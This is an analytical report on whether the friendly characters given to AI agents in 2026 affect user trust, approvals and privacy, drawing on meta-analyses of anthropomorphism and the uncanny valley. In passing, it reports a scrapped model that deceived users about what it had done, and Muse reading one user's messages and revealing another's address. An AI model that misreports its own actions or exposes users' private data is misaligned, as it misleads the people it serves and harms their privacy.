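# Whether the Appearance of AI Agents Is a Safety or Manipulation Concern

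## What an AI agent's appearance is and why it is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a user, such as sending messages or preparing purchases. Its appearance is what the user sees, such as a face, a cartoon body, a moving coloured shape or only a text box. In the first few years of popular chatbots, most had only a text box. In autumn 2026, several of the largest AI companies gave their agents characters and asked users to connect the agents to their inboxes, calendars and payment cards. Critics and companies disagree about whether the characters affect what people let the agents do, and whether any such effect is a concern.

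### The launches of autumn 2026

Meta announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card to keep the real card details hidden. Muse requests the user's approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

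Later that month Meta gave Muse a furry, rosy-cheeked mascot called Jolly. Sessa (2026), in *I nuovi agenti AI sono troppo carini per essere innocui*, describes Jolly as something between a yeti and an egg with human features, and says it is the agent's default face. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始“要脸”了* (2026), users can change the agent's look, name and clothes and hold a live video conversation with it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has an agent called Agrippa that wears a toga and a laurel wreath. 何 (2026), in *Meta、OpenAI為AI助理添吉祥物 專家憂用戶信任度過高*, put Muse's US downloads above 730,000 in the first ten days, and by mid-November Sessa reported a total of more than seven million.

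OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, describes always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that the agents have approval controls and went first to subscribers to two of ChatGPT's paid plans. A dot can have a bright, rounded character with a beret, a bow tie or glasses. Sataua's *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2026) notes that users can start without choosing a character or a name.

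The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot that appeared as a pillowy blue cloud named Kicker. It declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget files. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises the trial, adds that using such an agent means placing a massive amount of trust in the platform behind it.

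Google's Live Avatar, aimed at businesses, adds an animated figure to the Gemini assistant, with lips and facial expressions that follow the conversation in real time. It works in 97 languages and is available only to Gemini Enterprise customers, according to gen-ai.news' *Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar gives Google’s AI a face* (2026).

Microsoft, meanwhile, retired Mico as a core feature in August 2026 while merging its Copilot apps. Mico was an animated blob that Microsoft had introduced in October 2025 to accompany the Copilot assistant's voice mode. Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, lists it with Bob, Cortana and Clippy among the Microsoft characters that did not last. Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office, and many users found it more annoying than helpful.

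This history is a reason to doubt that a friendly character wins people over by itself, but it is less relevant to the present dispute. Clippy could offer advice about a letter but could not send it or pay for anything, so misplaced trust in it did users little harm. Mico was removed during a product merger, so its removal does not show how much people had trusted it.

### What counts as appearance

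An appearance cue is any visible feature of an agent (face, body, clothing, age, style, movement) that can shape what users infer about it. Examples include Jolly's cheeks, a dot's bow tie and Live Avatar's moving lips. If users see round eyes and conclude that the software is harmless, the eyes are a cue even if the designer didn't intend any message.

The definition of appearance excludes voice, wording and personality. Together with appearance and a name, these make up the agent's persona, the character it presents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists creating an avatar and customising how the agent communicates as separate options in Meta's settings. A user could therefore have a furry Muse that writes curt messages, or a faceless agent that writes effusive ones. Agents from Cue, a rival product made by the company Manus, each have their own email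 address, phone number and digital wallet, but no face. The founder of Manus still argues that such an agent might deserve to be called a person.

The separation matters because people often support claims about an agent's face with evidence about its manner. 凤凰网, for instance, explains the turn to mascots partly by citing research in which friendly assistants retained users better than professional ones did, but that friendliness can come entirely from wording. An experiment that changes an agent's face and tone together cannot show which caused the effect, and a company that removed the face in response might see no change.

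In this report, "avatar" always means the picture or animated figure that represents the agent. In video games and virtual reality, it usually means the figure that a player controls, and there is research on how people behave when they take on a different virtual body. AI agent products blur this distinction a little, since users dress and name their agents, and OpenAI's Japanese announcement calls a dot the user's 分身, or double. But the figure still represents the software, and the dispute is about what users infer about the software from looking at the figure.

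### Why people respond socially to software

Clifford Nass and colleagues gave the standard explanation for why a drawing might alter people's judgement of a program they know to be a program. In *Computers are Social Actors* (1994), they reported that people apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even though the same people agree that computers have no feelings or intentions. Nass and Youngme Moon later attributed this to "mindlessness", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for relying on familiar categories and habits without noticing what is different about the situation. A machine that produces words, reacts to its user and does a job that humans usually do is enough to set off the habit.

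In one of the experiments behind this idea, from 1997, participants rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as better on technical subjects. In another from the same year, people did more work for a computer that had previously helped them. In a 2010 experiment by E. J. Lee, participants liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but they also grew suspicious of its claims and dismissed more of its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. This is relevant to agents because people use them so that they can get on with other things.

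The triggers that Nass and colleagues identified were words, interactivity and a human role. An agent in a plain text box has all three, so these findings do not show that faces matter. Users will probably treat even a faceless agent socially to some degree, and studies need to measure what a face adds. Raoul Rickenberg and Byron Reeves found in 2000 that an animated character on a website increased users' trust in the site, but also made them more anxious and affected their performance, as if a person were watching them.

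The finding is also dated. Researchers who repeated early experiments about thirty years later found that people no longer responded socially to desktop computers, perhaps because the machines had become so familiar. Agents that carry out tasks and hold conversations are much newer to most people, so the social response may well be strong again. That has to be tested on agents, because experiments with desktop computers in the 1990s can't establish it.

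### What the companies and their critics say

OpenAI told Sataua that its design team wanted characters that were approachable and would not get in the way of work. It also said that names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart, particularly when several share a workspace, and that animated cues let users see when an agent is working. Telling agents apart has a practical use because users will soon be able to control several Dots, as Bonifacic reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026). Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design.

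Two of these reasons don't require a character. Labelled coloured squares would distinguish agents, and a progress bar would show that one was busy. Only approachability calls for a character that people find appealing, and approachability is what the critics object to. Making an agent approachable is also close to making it trusted. Lee (2026), in *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the aim as making assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy". A start-up called Pickle, whose app is a floating purple animal with big eyes, is more open about this. *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you* (Samoa News, 2026), an article by scholars of digital technologies, quotes Pickle's promotional material as promising that people will talk and share more with "something alive you grow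 attached to".

Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, described to Sataua a harmless way that a character can make an AI agent approachable. It is easier to ask whether someone has met Dots than to explain what an AI agent is, just as people say "Roomba" and not "autonomous robotic vacuum". But Joseph also described the critics' main worry. If a character seems cute and friendly, consumers may infer that the agent is "approachable, safe, trustworthy, easy to use", possibly before they have had much chance to judge its work.

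Sarah Saska, a social technologist whom 何 cites, similarly says that companies stress AI's power and unsolved safety problems to investors, regulators and researchers, then present the same technology to consumers as friendly, fun and low-risk. Lidia Velkova, of the firm Clever Together Futureproof, thinks the mascots are deliberate design choices that may make people quicker to trust these systems. The scholars in Samoa News call cute presentation that masks privacy concerns "cutewashing", though they grant that cute designs are not inherently sinister. Campaigners have separate objections about children.

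Some complaints about these products are not about their appearance. Kate Winick, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, worries that Muse by default uses people's interactions to train Meta's models and stores what they share. That concern would apply equally if Muse had no face. The face matters here only if it makes people less likely to find the setting and switch it off. Nobody in this debate has yet measured whether it does for Muse or Dots, so the critics are offering informed predictions.

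Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks both sides are taking the mascots too seriously. "It's entirely marketing," Zitron told Sataua, arguing that Jolly exists so that journalists will write that Meta has given AI a cute face. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, spent days posting Jolly memes, and Spotify and GitHub made their own versions of the character to announce that they worked with Muse. In *Don't Believe His Lies*, Dellinger (2026) accuses Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image, a reference to the Japanese style of drawing small, big-headed figures. Dellinger also points out that Muse had been near the top of Apple's App Store since its announcement earlier that month, before the enthusiasm for Jolly that followed Meta's Connect event. The download figures are therefore poor evidence that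 the mascot persuaded anyone.

Survey data do not settle the matter either. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents were unwilling to share card details, and only 31% would let an AI agent shop for them, even one that knew their tastes and past purchases. Fortune had already reported the survey by 11 September, three days after Muse appeared and well before Dots. The survey measured people's initial reluctance, so it cannot show whether a mascot reduces it.

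Zitron's view is also compatible with much of what the critics fear. A character designed to win headlines still appears on the screen where users decide what to connect. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so the company has a commercial reason to care about those decisions as well as about publicity. The mascots would be harmless marketing only if they influenced which app people install but not what people do with it. This claim about behaviour may be true, but it needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

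### The argument for concern

The critics rarely set out their case in full. Put together, it has five premises:

1. An agent's appearance changes how users judge it.
2. That change in judgement changes what users do, such as what they disclose, approve or connect.
3. The change does not track how reliable or safe the agent is.
4. The result is harmful enough to be a safety matter, or it comes about in a way that makes it manipulation.
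5. Controls on what agents say and do are not enough to deal with it.

A user's judgement of an agent does not always lead to action. Trust here means a user's belief that an agent is able, honest and well disposed enough to be depended on. Reliance means acting on what the agent says or does, such as following its advice or granting it access. Someone may find Jolly adorable and still refuse to give it a card number, so a study that measures only how adorable people find an agent does not show that anyone is at risk.

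The reliability premise is about calibration, the match between how much users rely on an agent and how reliable it is for the task. For example, the day before OpenAI launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned. Had OpenAI built Dots on the scrapped model, Kicker could have been the same pillowy blue cloud, and Newton could not have told the difference from its appearance.

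Some cues give users accurate information, such as an animation that plays only while an agent is working. People can also rely on an agent too little. Some of the respondents who would not share card details might have been willing if they had known about one-time cards. A friendly face that got them to try a sound product would bring their reliance closer to the right level, but only by luck, because the same face could also get them to try an unsound one.

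Meta has a serious answer on controls. Muse shows users a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and users choose how much access it gets to each app. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Some protections work regardless of what the user thinks of Jolly. A one-time card, for example, hides the user's real card number from the merchant. Others depend on the user's judgement. When Muse asks permission to send an email, the protection depends on how much attention the user gives the request, and if a friendly face lowers that attention, it weakens the control. The last premise is therefore plausible for approval prompts and access settings, but much weaker for protections that need no decision from the user.

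### Safety and manipulation are different charges

The fourth premise contains two claims, which people who are uneasy about mascots tend to treat as one. The first is that an agent's appearance is a safety concern because it leads to harm, such as leaked messages or unwanted purchases, often or severely enough to need managing. The second is that the appearance manipulates people, which means influencing them by getting around or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, but every version concerns how the influence works and not only its results.

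An AI agent's appearance can be a safety concern without being manipulative, or the reverse. Suppose a company gives its agent a plain, tidy figure only so that users can tell it apart from other agents, and some users take the tidiness as a sign of competence and stop checking its work. If the agent then sends confidential files to the wrong people, the company has a safety problem, though it would be a stretch to say that it manipulated anyone. Now suppose a mascot droops and looks hurt whenever a user tries to cancel a cheap subscription, and some users keep paying because they feel sorry for it. Losing a few dollars a month is hardly a safety matter, but the design uses their pity to keep them subscribed and gives them no information about whether the subscription is worth having.

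The safety and manipulation charges also require different evidence. Muse has reportedly read one user's text messages and given out another's home address without their knowledge. For such incidents to support a safety case against Jolly, a critic would have to show that people granted Muse access more freely because of the face. A critic alleging manipulation would not need to cite an incident, but would have to show how the face influences the people who see it.

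## Human likeness, realism and first impressions

The first premise of the argument is that an agent's appearance changes how users judge it. Researchers have mostly tested this by varying how human an agent seems. They might give a chatbot a name and a portrait for one group but not another, or show some participants a photorealistic face and others a cartoon, and then ask everyone for ratings. Human likeness is only one part of appearance, which also includes differences such as Jolly's fur or whether an agent is a dot or a cloud. But researchers have run enough experiments on human likeness to average the results.

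### How to read a pooled result

A single experiment with sixty participants can overestimate or underestimate an effect by chance. A meta-analysis reduces this error by combining many experiments. Researchers search for every study that meets a fixed set of rules, convert each result into a common unit, and calculate an average that usually gives more weight to larger studies. They generally assume that the true effect varies from study to study, so the pooled number is an average of different effects, and the effect of a particular design could be much larger or smaller.

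Researchers often compare results using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one group rates a plain chatbot 4.0 out of 7 on average, another group rates a more humanlike version 4.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.4, the difference is 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.36 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so researchers multiply it by 1 − 3/(4df − 1), where df is the total number of participants minus two. With 20 people in each group, the correction lowers it by only 2%.

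By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A g can also be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the more humanlike version responds more favourably than a randomly chosen person who saw the less humanlike one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, that chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a g of 0.36, this is about Φ(0.25), or 60%, compared with 50% if the design made no difference.

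### What human touches add

The main result of Klein's *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis of text-based chatbots, is an average effect of 0.36. Klein pooled 800 results from 142 papers with 41,642 participants, after searching for both published and unpublished research. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.27 to 0.44, or from 58% to 62% in the two-person contest. The average effect is therefore small but fairly certain. The gain for any one chatbot is much harder to predict, because the benefit varied with the kind of response and the conditions of the experiment.

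This supports the premise but doesn't show how much a face contributes, because Klein's average covers social cues in general and combines outcomes ranging from liking and rapport to trust and behaviour. Li's doctoral thesis, which draws on three experiments and a meta-analysis, found that visual and verbal cues create different impressions. Visual cues mainly made people perceive a humanlike physical appearance, which Li treats as distinct from a humanlike mind. A portrait might therefore make a chatbot look more like a person without making anyone think it understands more. Someone deciding whether to let an agent write to a lawyer presumably cares more about what it understands than about how it looks.

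Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, put separate numbers on different cues. They pooled 44 studies of trust with 4,147 participants, and their definition of a social robot was broad enough to include chatbots and virtual assistants. They reported correlations, for which 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. A more humanlike appearance had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.12 with trust, and the confidence interval included zero. That is equivalent to a g of a little over 0.2, or about 56% to 57% in the two-person contest. Language did better, at 0.22. (Some of their results are ranges because several papers had reported only that an effect was "not significant". Xu and colleagues calculated the average once with those effects counted as zero and once without them.)

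"Appearance" in that analysis meant features such as body shape and size. Movement was a separate category, with a correlation of 0.20 to 0.31, as were facial expression and gaze, at 0.17 to 0.28. The analysis suggests that a still picture has little effect and that a face which moves, smiles and looks at the user may have more. If so, Google's Live Avatar, whose lips and expressions follow the conversation, is more likely to affect trust than a static portrait. However, each estimate for movement and faces is based on only four to eight studies, while the thirteen studies behind the estimate for appearance agreed closely with one another.

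One explanation Xu and colleagues offer for why a human shape adds so little is that people often see a machine-like interface as objective and reliable, so making it look human trades one source of trust for another. They also suggest that the novelty has worn off now that people meet humanlike characters so often.

Some individual experiments with robots had suggested more strongly that human likeness increases trust. Xu and colleagues describe one in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a humanlike robot than with a machine-like one, and interpret this as a sign of greater trust. But many robots are in the same room as the people who rate them, and the pooled results showed that social cues affected trust more when a robot was physically present. Results for robots may therefore overstate how much a figure on a phone can affect trust.

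*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* separated appearance from conversation more cleanly than most experiments, by independently varying whether a counsellor looked human or machine-like and how humanlike its conversation was. Appearance had no significant overall effect on trust or intimacy, but participants rated the machine-like counsellor as more authentic, by 3.86 to 3.40. That gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, which is as large as Klein's average and in the opposite direction. The machine-like counsellor also scored higher on anthropomorphism, so looking human did not make the counsellor seem more human. The null result for trust is weaker evidence, because an experiment with roughly 190 participants would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about seven times in ten.

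Appearance may also change what people want from an agent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers several experiments on human likeness that found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In one study it describes, warmth earned humanlike chatbots more trust than competence did, while competence worked better for machine-like chatbots. If that pattern holds for agents, a company could make people trust its agent less by giving it a human face but leaving its messages curt.

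Researchers find stronger associations when they measure how human an agent seems to people. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of breathing companion robots, perceived human likeness strongly predicted how trustworthy participants thought a robot was. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes a robot may rate it higher on every scale, so such a result can't show that a more human design would increase trust.

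### The uncanny valley

Human likeness can also put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a figure more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they find it eerie. Their liking recovers only as the figure becomes hard to tell from a person. This dip is called the "uncanny valley" because of its shape on a graph of liking against human likeness. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some blame a mismatch between features, such as realistic skin around lifeless eyes. Others point to the difficulty of deciding whether the figure is a person, or to an evolved wariness of disease and danger.

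Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, pooled 247 effects from 72 studies and found a penalty for almost human figures of g = 1.01 (interval 0.80 to 1.22), equivalent to about 76% in the two-person contest. There are good reasons to think the true penalty is smaller than this estimate, which is nearly three times the benefit that Klein found for human touches.

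Publication bias probably inflated the uncanny valley effect in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and a small study reaches significance only if its effect is large, so published work can contain too many small studies with large effects. The meta-analysis showed this pattern. When Diel and colleagues left out the 66 least precise effects, this excess was no longer significant and the average effect fell to 0.68. They also had to exclude 26 otherwise eligible studies that reported too little detail to calculate an effect, mostly in cases where the result was not significant. However, the distribution of p-values across the studies suggested a true effect, so bias probably did not create the uncanny valley.

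The headline figure also combines two comparisons. The difference was 1.34 when researchers compared the eerie figures with real people or figures close to them, and 0.64 when they compared them with more obviously artificial figures. Part of the larger number may reflect a preference for people, whom participants tend to find more likeable and attractive than dolls or robots. The 0.64 is more relevant to a company choosing between a cartoon and an almost human face, unless it can make a face that passes for a real person.

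The uncanny valley also applies to animals. Four studies used pictures of animals, and their effects averaged 1.94. A furry mascot could therefore be unsettling if its designers made it look almost like a real animal, though Jolly is unlikely to have this problem. Diel and colleagues also describe experiments in which exaggerated expressions looked stranger the more realistically the faces were drawn. This may be why a cartoon can have enormous eyes that would be disturbing in a photorealistic face.

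### Experiments in which realism helped

Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, expected viewers to trust a cartoon-like presenter more than a realistic one. Their 491 participants in Germany each watched one of four one-minute videos in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The videos used the same script, but the presenter was male or female and either realistic, with detailed skin, or cartoon-like. Participants then rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

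The realistic presenters scored higher on all three measures, by about 0.2 standard deviations for expertise, 0.3 for integrity and 0.4 for benevolence. The presenter's gender also affected expertise ratings. The largest gain was in benevolence, although skin texture doesn't show whether a presenter means well. All the presenters came from the same video generator and read the same words, so viewers had no reason to credit one with better intentions than another. The experiment therefore also offers some support for the premise that changes in judgement do not track reliability.

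Baake and colleagues' study has weaknesses as a test of realism. With only one video for each combination, the realistic presenters may have done better because they were better looking or more smoothly animated. Participants often answered "don't know" to the trust questions, and the main analyses include only about 400 of the 491 people. In earlier interviews, participants had found it hard to judge an animated figure's integrity at all. The study also left the videos unlabelled and asked only afterwards whether people thought the presenter was AI-generated, whereas people who open Muse or Dots already know they are dealing with an AI.

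A wider comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants and sorted the figures into low, medium and high realism. It used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two designs that no study has tested side by side, as long as both have been tested against a third. People found highly realistic figures more attractive than the others and trusted them more than cartoon-like ones, although the result for trust was barely significant (p = 0.046). Medium-realism figures ranked as the eeriest, as Mori would have predicted, but the differences in eeriness, based on five studies, were not significant.

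Cartoon-like figures may do better on phones and laptops than that overall result suggests. When Tao and colleagues separated virtual reality from flat media such as video, cartoon-like figures on flat screens ranked above medium-realism ones for both trust and attractiveness. They suggest this is because people are used to seeing cartoons on flat screens, which is also where Jolly and the dots appear. However, some of the pooled studies concerned the participant's own virtual face or body, and people may judge a figure that represents them differently from one that represents a piece of software.

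### Why the findings conflict

The figures' limited realism explains much of the conflict. Diel and colleagues point out that a valley can appear only if an experiment has at least three levels of human likeness, and Baake and colleagues had two. Their participants rated the "highly realistic" presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism on average, and the stylised ones 2.07. Both kinds may have been too unrealistic to reach the valley, in the range where Mori also expected more realism to make figures more likeable. Baake and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also suggest that AI-generated figures may be further from the valley than researchers had assumed. The low realism scores make the first explanation more likely. A company that commissioned a much more lifelike presenter because of this result might find that people liked it less.

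The size of the uncanny valley effect also depends on how researchers make their images, and many experiments use images that no company would release. Distorting the features of a face produced the largest effect in the meta-analysis, at 1.46. Blending a photograph of a person in steps with a picture of a robot or a doll produced an effect of 0.94. Diel and colleagues observe that the robot and the doll were designed to appeal to people, but nobody designed the blended images in between. Companies can test their characters and discard the unsettling ones, so experiments with distorted or blended faces probably overstate the risk that a finished product will unsettle people.

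Studies that use pictures of existing robots and animated characters are closer to real design, but the pictures also differ in lighting, expression and pose, so it is hard to know what people are reacting to. When Diel and colleagues kept only the studies that had standardised such pictures, the effect was 0.82 and no longer significant, but only three studies were left, too few to show that the effect had disappeared.

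The experiments also measure different responses. Eeriness, liking and trust are related, but a figure can score well on one and badly on another. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the film *The Polar Express*, played by Tom Hanks, who can seem warm as a character and uncanny as an animation. So a realistic presenter could be both more trusted than a cartoon and slightly eerier, with each experiment reporting only half of this. (Whether any of these ratings predict what people do is a separate question.)

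The task may matter too. Baake and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted realistic agents more in formal settings, such as medical tasks, while stylised agents did better in informal social settings. A science presenter is closer to the formal end. Muse and Dots are harder to place because the same cloud or furry creature may chat about the weekend and then prepare a payment.

### Agents that answer back

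Most uncanny valley research uses pictures or videos of figures that cannot respond to the viewer. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a systematic review by psychologists at the University of Bucharest, covers live exchanges with such agents, which have an animated face or body and talk with their users. The reviewers screened more than 21,000 records and found 29 eligible studies. They judged that eight showed an uncanny valley and that the results of the other 21 were unclear.

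That is weak support for the uncanny valley in conversation, but it isn't good evidence against it either. The reviewers rated 17 of the 29 studies as weak in quality and none as strong. About half used questionnaires that the researchers had written for their own study. Exchanges averaged 11 minutes in the studies where the length was known, and no study followed people over time. These are first impressions, whereas someone who gives an agent access to an inbox may see its face every day for months. In one of the studies, with 48 participants, people became more accepting of an agent's displays of emotion after interacting with it. Early unease or charm could similarly fade with exposure.

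Some of the studies also changed many things at once. One compared a text-only agent with an agent that blinked, breathed, shifted its posture and nodded, and people preferred the second. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding about movement, but it doesn't show which of the four behaviours helped, or whether a simple moving shape would have worked as well. In another study, an agent that spoke of its own feelings, such as being hungry, seemed more uncanny than one that recognised the user's feelings. That unease comes from what the agent says about itself, so redrawing its face would not remove it.

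Few of these experiments involved anything like a current AI agent. Xu and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2020, and Diel and colleagues in March 2021, before conversational systems built on large language models were widely used. Many of the agents in the Bucharest review followed scripts, and in a few studies a hidden person controlled the agent. Tao and colleagues, whose search ran to April 2025, still describe systematic research on AI-driven assistants as scarce. It is hard to guess whether the older results overstate or understate the effect of a human face on current agents' users. Users can judge a fluent agent by much more than its face, which could make the face matter less. But a fluent agent could also meet the expectations that a human face raises, which the older agents often failed to do.

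Mascots are another gap in the research. The Bucharest reviewers left out agents that look like machines or pets because they expected people to find them less uncanny, so their conclusions don't extend to most of the characters that companies launched in autumn 2026. One study they included tested a character fairly similar to Jolly, a Muppet-like figure that resembled neither a person nor any existing animal. Of the characters tested, it drew the most negative emotions, and participants kept the greatest distance from it. The participants were 25 children, about eight years old on average, and the reviewers rated the study as weak.

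## From first impressions to trust and action

Human likeness usually has a small effect on how people judge an agent, and the effect can be positive or negative. The second premise of the argument for concern is that this change in judgement alters what users disclose, approve or connect. The third is that the change does not track how reliable or safe the agent is. Researchers have tested these two premises much less often than they have studied first impressions, and many of their experiments ask people what they would do without observing what they do.

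### An old gap between ratings and behaviour

In the 1990s, some designers of educational software hoped that an animated character would make people work better as well as enjoy themselves more, an idea known as the persona effect. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without a visible humanlike figure, and pooled 25 studies in a meta-analysis. The figures had significantly larger effects on what people said in questionnaires and interviews than on how well they did a task or how much they remembered.

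Part of the explanation may be that a questionnaire draws attention to the character, while a test score depends mostly on ability and effort. The gap is a good reason not to treat a high rating as a prediction of behaviour. But the older research measured task performance and memory, while the concern with AI agents is whether their appearance affects the permissions people give them. The research leaves that question open, because a student might learn nothing extra from an animated tutor and still be more willing to give it a password.

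### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief and reliance is an action, so researchers measure them differently. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) measured trust by asking people about an assistant's competence, benevolence and integrity.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured reliance by whether people changed a decision to follow an AI's advice. With an AI agent, reliance can also mean leaving its work unchecked. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A tired user may approve a request from an agent they distrust because refusing would mean doing the job themselves, and someone who trusts Muse completely may not use it to book travel because they have no trips planned.

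Many experiments measure what people say they intend to do. These intentions are closer to reliance than ratings of warmth are, but people face no consequences for stating them.

Reliance is poorly calibrated when it doesn't match an agent's reliability. Users can accept bad requests or advice (overreliance) or reject good ones (underreliance), and their overall level of caution does not show which mistakes they make. Suppose an agent makes a bad request one time in twenty, and its user refuses one request in twenty. The two rates match, but if the user picks the refusals at random, 95% of the bad requests will still go through. To find out whether a face harms calibration, researchers have to include some bad requests and count how often users approve them.

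### Does a portrait make people trust advice?

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's portrait separately from other humanlike features. In the experiment, 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly or a mechanical writing style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations and received a specific recommendation. They then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice, but did not invest any money.

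The photograph made the adviser seem slightly more human, by 0.13 standard deviations. Friendly wording added 0.18, and the name added almost nothing. None of the three had a detectable effect on trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. An experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, so any increase in trust from the photograph is probably smaller than that.

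People who felt that the adviser was more human did trust it more. Felt human-likeness correlated with trust in the adviser's competence (0.39) and with emotional trust (0.59). Reani and colleagues therefore suggest that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human an adviser seems. But even if this were entirely true, the photograph would increase trust in competence by only about 0.04 points, because it raised felt human-likeness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and each of those points was associated with 0.22 points more trust in competence. The correlations were also probably inflated because the same people gave both ratings, as in the study of breathing robots.

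People's responses to a humanlike adviser depended on their financial knowledge. Among people who rated their own knowledge as low, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with a 0.09-point drop in perceived risk, through greater trust in the adviser's competence. Among people who rated their knowledge as high, the drop through trust was only 0.06 points, and a direct association with a 0.16-point rise in perceived risk outweighed it. A humanlike adviser thus seemed to reassure novices slightly and make knowledgeable people slightly warier. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable users may take warmth as a sign that the adviser is trying to sell them something.

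An older experiment they describe found a similar split. Adding human eyes to a gambling machine made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less.

If the pattern held for AI agents, the people most reassured by a humanlike design would be those least able to check the agent's work. That would support the critics, but the evidence is weak because the slopes are small and participants assessed their own knowledge. Across the whole sample, people who found the adviser more human rated the investment as slightly riskier, with a correlation of 0.10. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that human touches may make users feel safer.

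### What people say they would do

In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 people in the United States to imagine that they had just had a dental implant. Participants watched a video about caring for it, presented by a real woman, a nearly photorealistic AI avatar or a more stylised animated one, all using the same script. Some of the people who saw an avatar also learned that AI had generated the video.

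Without that notice, the realistic avatar did as well as the real woman. People rated their likelihood of following the instructions at 6.53 out of 7 for the avatar and 6.52 for the woman. The animated avatar scored 6.27, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations, and it reduced people's willingness to return to the same dentist by 0.53. The groups did equally well on a quiz about the instructions, so the people who saw the animated avatar understood the advice just as well but were a little less inclined to follow it. Because the advice was sound, this is a small case of underreliance.

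This result complicates the fear that cartoonish characters make people lower their guard and comply. The effect may be smaller when the task is booking a restaurant, because a dentist's instructions are a formal, medical matter, where earlier research also suggested that realistic figures do better. All the averages were close to the top of the scale, so the animated avatar weakened a strong intention to follow the advice without turning many people against it.

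In a second experiment, 256 new participants watched a realistic avatar that was either male or female. Women said they were more likely to follow instructions from the male avatar (6.69) than from the female one (6.37). Men showed no clear preference (6.10 for the male avatar and 6.28 for the female one). The difference between women and men was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the experiment used only one avatar of each gender, so the result should be replicated before it is used in product design.

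In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) found that a close copy of a real person can be less persuasive than the original. They filmed a man recommending screening for pancreatic cancer and made an AI avatar of him. Each of their 211 Chinese participants saw either the man or the avatar, introduced as either an oncologist in a white coat or a video blogger in casual clothes. The researchers told everyone the man had written the message. Intention to be screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 among participants who saw the man and 5.44 among those who saw the avatar, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

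Participants thought the avatar bore less responsibility for the accuracy and consequences of the message, and this difference was larger for the doctor than for the blogger. People may expect a doctor to answer for medical advice and doubt that a copy can. But only the avatar videos carried a notice that AI had generated them, as Chinese rules require, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the avatar from that of the notice. Wang and colleagues also did not examine whether screening would have benefited the viewers, so it's unclear whether their weaker intention to get screened was a bad outcome.

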